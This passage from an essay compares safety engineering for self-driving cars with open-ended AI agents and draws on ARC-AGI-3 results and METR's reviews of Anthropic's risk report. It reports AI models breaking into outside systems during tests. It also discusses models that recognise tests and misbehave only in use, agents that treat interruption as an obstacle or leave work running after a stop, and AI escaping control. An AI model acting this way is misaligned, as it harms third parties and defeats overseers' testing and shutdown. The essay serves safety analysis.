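| Does past use resemble future use? | Mostly, until the company expands to new places | Less, because people ask for more as agents improve |
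| Is there a safe stop? | Usually, though not everywhere | Usually before the first action; midway, only with preparation |
| How many copies share a flaw? | Thousands of cars | Possibly millions of sessions |
| Can people survive the worst failure and learn from it? | Society can, even if the victims do not | Perhaps not, for the most capable agents |

Vehicles and open-ended agents both have too many possible action sequences to test one by one. With 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, as in the traffic experiment by Feng and colleagues, a vehicle has about 1.5 quadrillion possible sequences in one second. But most of these produce nearly the same drive, so engineers can test braking at 5 and 6 m/s² and reasonably assume that the result at 5.5 lies in between. That assumption doesn't carry over to computer commands, where a one-letter change in a folder's name can make an agent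 delete something unrelated.

### Hazards that the agent creates

Analysts who use STPA assume they can list a system's commands and ask when each would be dangerous. The refund agent has few enough commands for this. The website agent has, in effect, one command, "run a program", which covers everything from reading a log to erasing a disk.

Surprises also come from different sources. For a self-driving car, they come mostly from the road, such as snow on a kerb. The car's software can also get priorities wrong, as Waymo's did, but its actions are still limited to driving. A capable agent can devise a plan that nobody considered, and that plan may be hazardous.

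Suppose the website agent finds that the server keeps running out of memory, sees that the nightly backup uses a lot of it, and switches the backup off. The site stays up all weekend, but the company has no recent copy of its data, even though every machine worked as documented and no input was unusual. An analyst who studied the website in advance would have had little reason to think about backups.

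A more capable agent can think of more plans that have serious side effects. Suppose one workable plan in 100 has such an effect. A weak agent that can think of five plans has a 95% chance of finding only harmless ones, while a strong agent that can think of 1,000 will find about ten harmful ones. The strong agent may also be better at telling harmful plans from harmless ones, but only if it looks for side effects, and its instructions mentioned only the website.

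*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. This ordinary human mistake led to break-ins because the models were capable of carrying them out.

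Part of hazard analysis carries over to open-ended agents. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with the losses that people want to prevent. A loss such as "the company can no longer restore its data" covers a disabled backup and every other cause, so a list of unacceptable losses is far shorter than a list of causes. Where the task allows, engineers can also enforce part of this list directly, for example by denying a website agent permission to change the backup settings.

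### Estimates and invented scenarios

Statistical estimates and deployment simulation both depend on future situations coming from much the same source as past ones. Suppose an agent's log holds 100,000 tasks, of which 1,000 are each the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate gives a 1% chance that the next task will be of a new kind. The developer then releases a version that can work for days instead of minutes, and a fifth of requests are now for long projects that nobody would have given the old version. If nearly all of these are new kinds of task, the true chance is about 21%.

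Engineers rarely need to question whether a car behaves in tests as it does in use, but with agents this is another assumption that may fail. Casper and Mindermann list a model's ability to recognise tests among the behaviours that now pose a major challenge to safety testing in practice. If a model recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves only on tasks it does not recognise as tests, then only about 150 of 3,000 tests without a failure would show how it behaves in use. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2%, and the developer could not tell which figure applied.

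These problems are small when the job is stable and high-volume. Someone who uses an agent to sort invoices, for example, can estimate the agent's error rate much as a factory estimates its rate of faulty parts.

Scenario generation needs a generator that can represent the dangerous situation. This is easier for agents in one respect, because a language model can generate an inbox or a set of files more convincingly than a driving simulator can reproduce deep water. But when an agent tries something unexpected, the simulator has to produce the consequences. In the website example, it would have to include the fact that the server runs a backup and that losing the backup matters on Monday. A generator can therefore expose many failures in agents, as it does in cars, but it can't establish an upper limit on the number that remain.

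### Repair, and failures that nobody survives

To repair a system after it fails, people must notice the failure, correct its cause and get the correction to every copy in time. Nolte and colleagues argue that a company with a good safety culture should be able, in severe cases, to ground its fleet of automated vehicles until it has dealt with the problem.

Software agents make some of this easier. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once without stranding vehicles at junctions. An agent's log also records its steps as text, which can be searched. After finding the fourth of the incidents described above, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. However, an earlier search of about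 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. The incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August.

A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that define it. Casper and Mindermann describe the resulting risks as irreversible. Even a repair that reaches every copy may cover too narrow a class of failures, as Waymo's did.

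All of this assumes that people can still fix what went wrong. A car crash can kill people, but the engineers, the regulator and the courts survive to learn from it. An AI system that permanently escaped human control, or helped cause a global catastrophe, might leave nobody able to fix the problem.

The cycle of failing and fixing can itself be too dangerous in such a world. Koopman's heavy-tail fleet logs about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If each surprise had a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsurvivable, the chance of getting through all of them would be

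0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%.

The developer would more likely than not be ruined before finishing the first thousand repairs, with most of the tail still to come.

A clean record is also harder to interpret when the failures in question are unsurvivable. Anyone who checks the record will find none, because such a failure would have left nobody to look. People who study this kind of reasoning disagree about how much a clean record should reassure survivors, but survivors can't treat it like a count of crashes.

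The best reply is that smaller failures usually come before catastrophic ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a forum post marking a year since the book of the same name, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yet its review of 2026 is largely a list of failures that people survived, including OpenAI agents that reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems. Developers did respond. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

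Whether small failures give enough warning of a large one depends on how closely they resemble it. In driving the resemblance is strong, since a near miss and a crash may differ by half a metre. It may be weaker for agents. A model that lacks the ability to do something dangerous fails harmlessly every time it tries, but a later model may succeed. Developers get a warning before that happens only if they treat each harmless attempt as a serious incident, rather than counting only attempts that cause damage.

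### ARC-AGI-3 and the case that capability helps

Novelty detectors rely on dangerous inputs looking different from the training data. This assumption is even weaker for an open-ended agent than for a car, because almost every task is new in some detail.

A sufficiently capable agent may not need a separate detector. People who have never met an elephant on the road still know to brake for one, because they reason from what they know about large animals. If an agent can reason equally well, the number of rare cases matters much less, since one general skill covers thousands of them.

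There is now strong evidence for part of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to explore, infer the goal, build a model of how the game works and plan a way to win. People can solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

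| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at launch | March | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it recorded the rules of each game in its own compact notation.

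Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect September result to the "harness", the software around the model. That fairly explains the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but the harness contains no solutions to the games, and scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% without it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a team outside OpenAI, Tufa Labs, won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. The harness matters for safety because the same model can cope much better or worse with novelty depending on how it stores its memory. A test in one harness therefore doesn't settle how the model will do in another.

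These results refute the older claim that such systems can't handle situations they haven't seen, but they don't show that an agent will recognise what is dangerous about a new situation.

The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game can press a button to find out what it does without hurting anyone. Doing the same in a hospital's records or a company's payment system may cause harm, so an agent there should use trial and error, the skill that the games reward most, more sparingly than any other.

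A game also has a goal that determines whether the player has done well. By that standard, the website agent that switched off the backup would have done well, because it reached its goal in few steps. Real hazards are often effects on people or property that the goal leaves out, and an agent that is better at reaching goals by unexpected routes can cause those effects more often.

Finally, the player can hardly miss that the game is unfamiliar, whereas the agent merging the twins' hospital records had no such cue.

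METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, saw a similar gap in June. It ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But the model still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to pursue. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, but the ability to solve hard tasks needs to be measured separately from the ability to judge what to aim for.

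In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the new ability is, and expects many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world. Marcus thinks models will do best where a program can check the answer. That is a bad sign for hazard recognition, since nobody has an automatic check for a danger they haven't thought of. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), users soon reported faults in GPT-6.2 Astra after it became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

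Researchers could test the missing skill directly by building unfamiliar games in which the quickest route to the goal destroys something another player needs. They would leave clues to this harm in the scene and count how often the agent notices and takes a longer route. If a model did well on many such games without knowing what they measured, that would be much better evidence for the hopeful view than any score on ARC-AGI-3.

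### Stopping a system that can plan

Fallback requires a safe state that the system or a person can still bring about. Agents often meet this condition because developers can make many digital actions reversible, whereas a car in a tunnel may have nowhere safe to stop.

Unlike a stopped car, an agent can leave work running after somebody closes its session. It may already have started programs on other machines, scheduled a job for midnight or handed part of the work to a second agent. Stopping it fully therefore requires a record of everything it has set going.

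An agent that plans may also treat an interruption as an obstacle to finishing its task, a problem that a brake pedal doesn't have. That risk is a good reason to keep the stop control out of the agent's reach, as Casper and Mindermann recommend. If developers do that, fallback probably carries over better than the other methods, because it doesn't depend on predicting the failure. But it can't restore what the agent has already destroyed or take back what it has sent.

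### What Cummings, Koopman and Widen take from driving

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who had recently been senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued in 2023 that people could already learn what to expect from AI in general by looking at self-driving cars. Cummings's IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* points out that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses from past data, so their failures are hard to predict. For example, by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about two Tesla models braking hard for no apparent reason, a failure known as phantom braking.

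Cummings also argues that such systems cannot judge whether their own estimates are good enough to act on, that they need constant updating as the world changes, and that a safe response by one machine can cause trouble for everyone around it. Cummings proposes that regulators set operating boundaries rather than leave companies to police themselves.

Cummings wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you. Now that language models run programs and move money, the lessons from driving apply to them more than they did in 2023. But Cummings's claim that these models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information" was too strong. ARC-AGI-3 consists almost entirely of tasks with missing information, and some leading models now seldom guess when they don't know a fact. An agent can also read about a new development during a task, whereas Cummings thought it would have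 to wait until the subject was common enough to enter the training data.

The advice on boundaries is harder to assess, because a regulator can't define the limits of "general office work" as clearly as those of a city. It could still set limits for particular uses, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent changes a patient's record. Those limits would apply however the agent came to make the change.

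A human driver handles unexpected events, stays within the vehicle's limits, cooperates with other road users, and answers to the law and to ordinary ethics. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that without a driver, engineers must build all of this into the machine or assign it to someone else. They suggest that the same will be true of many other safety-critical systems, and that the problem will become more pressing as automation outpaces people's ability to oversee it.

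They also want to define a system as acceptably safe if it meets a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one. For example, a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths could lower total risk and still not be acceptably safe. They add that a loss can be severe enough to be an overriding concern, however unlikely it is.

Hard constraints and an emphasis on severity both transfer well to agents. A constraint such as "never enter a system without permission" applies even to plans that nobody has imagined, and an agent can't offset a break-in by doing other tasks well. The emphasis on severity suits failures that nobody would survive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss gives a result that depends almost entirely on a guess.

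There are two good objections to relying on constraints. First, people have to write them down, so the list can have gaps, and an agent that is good at finding unexpected plans is also good at finding those gaps. Second, a constraint could delay a technology that would have halved road deaths, and more people would die in the meantime. The second objection is weaker for catastrophic risks, since no amount of ordinary benefit makes up for losing the ability to correct mistakes.

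Koopman said that machine learning breaks the traditional process in which engineers specify a system and then verify it. Nolte and colleagues, also writing about driving, reply that the open environment causes much of the breakdown. If they are right, developers of agents shouldn't expect better insight into neural networks to solve the problem by itself. Knowing exactly how the website agent chose its plan would help a great deal, but someone would still have to realise that the backup mattered.

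### METR and safety through limited capability

A safety argument based on a system's limited capabilities avoids most of these difficulties. A shuttle that can't exceed 5 mph is unlikely to kill anyone, whatever situation it misreads. AI developers have relied on a similar argument, that their models aren't yet able to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a long safety case published in August 2026. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that its threat modelling is sufficient. The last claim is much like a carmaker's claim to have found enough triggering conditions.

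METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

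The logic is easiest to follow as a product:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model attempts something catastrophic × chance that the attempt succeeds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence about a model's aims shows only that the chance of an attempt is at most 10%, and that an attempt would succeed once in 10,000 times. The chance of a successful attempt is then at most one in 100,000. A later model behaves identically in every alignment test but would succeed one time in ten. The limit rises to one in 100, a thousand times as high, even though the evidence about the model's aims is the same.

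This argument is excellent while it holds, because it covers unknown unknowns without anyone having to name them. But each improvement in the product weakens it, and the developer is working hard to make those improvements. Anthropic's own risk ratings have also risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned autonomous actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

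The limit on capability is also getting harder to measure. In June, METR could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities with the hard tasks it had, although other evidence led it to think the model was unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The same blog post notes that models have saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, so the tests no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

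A threshold for the risk that AI will automate research is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

As models become more capable, a developer can rely less on their being unable to cause harm. It then needs stronger evidence about what its models try to do, or whether its safeguards would stop them. METR found these parts of Anthropic's case less convincing. Cotra doubts that anyone has settled methods for getting this evidence yet, and thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months.

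A developer that still argues its model is safe because its capabilities are limited could at least say in advance when that argument would no longer hold. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are a useful example. The developer would name the tasks that the model must fail for the argument to hold, and have outsiders run them before each release. If the model passed them, or if the tests had become too easy to be informative, the developer would have to argue for safety on other grounds or withhold the model.
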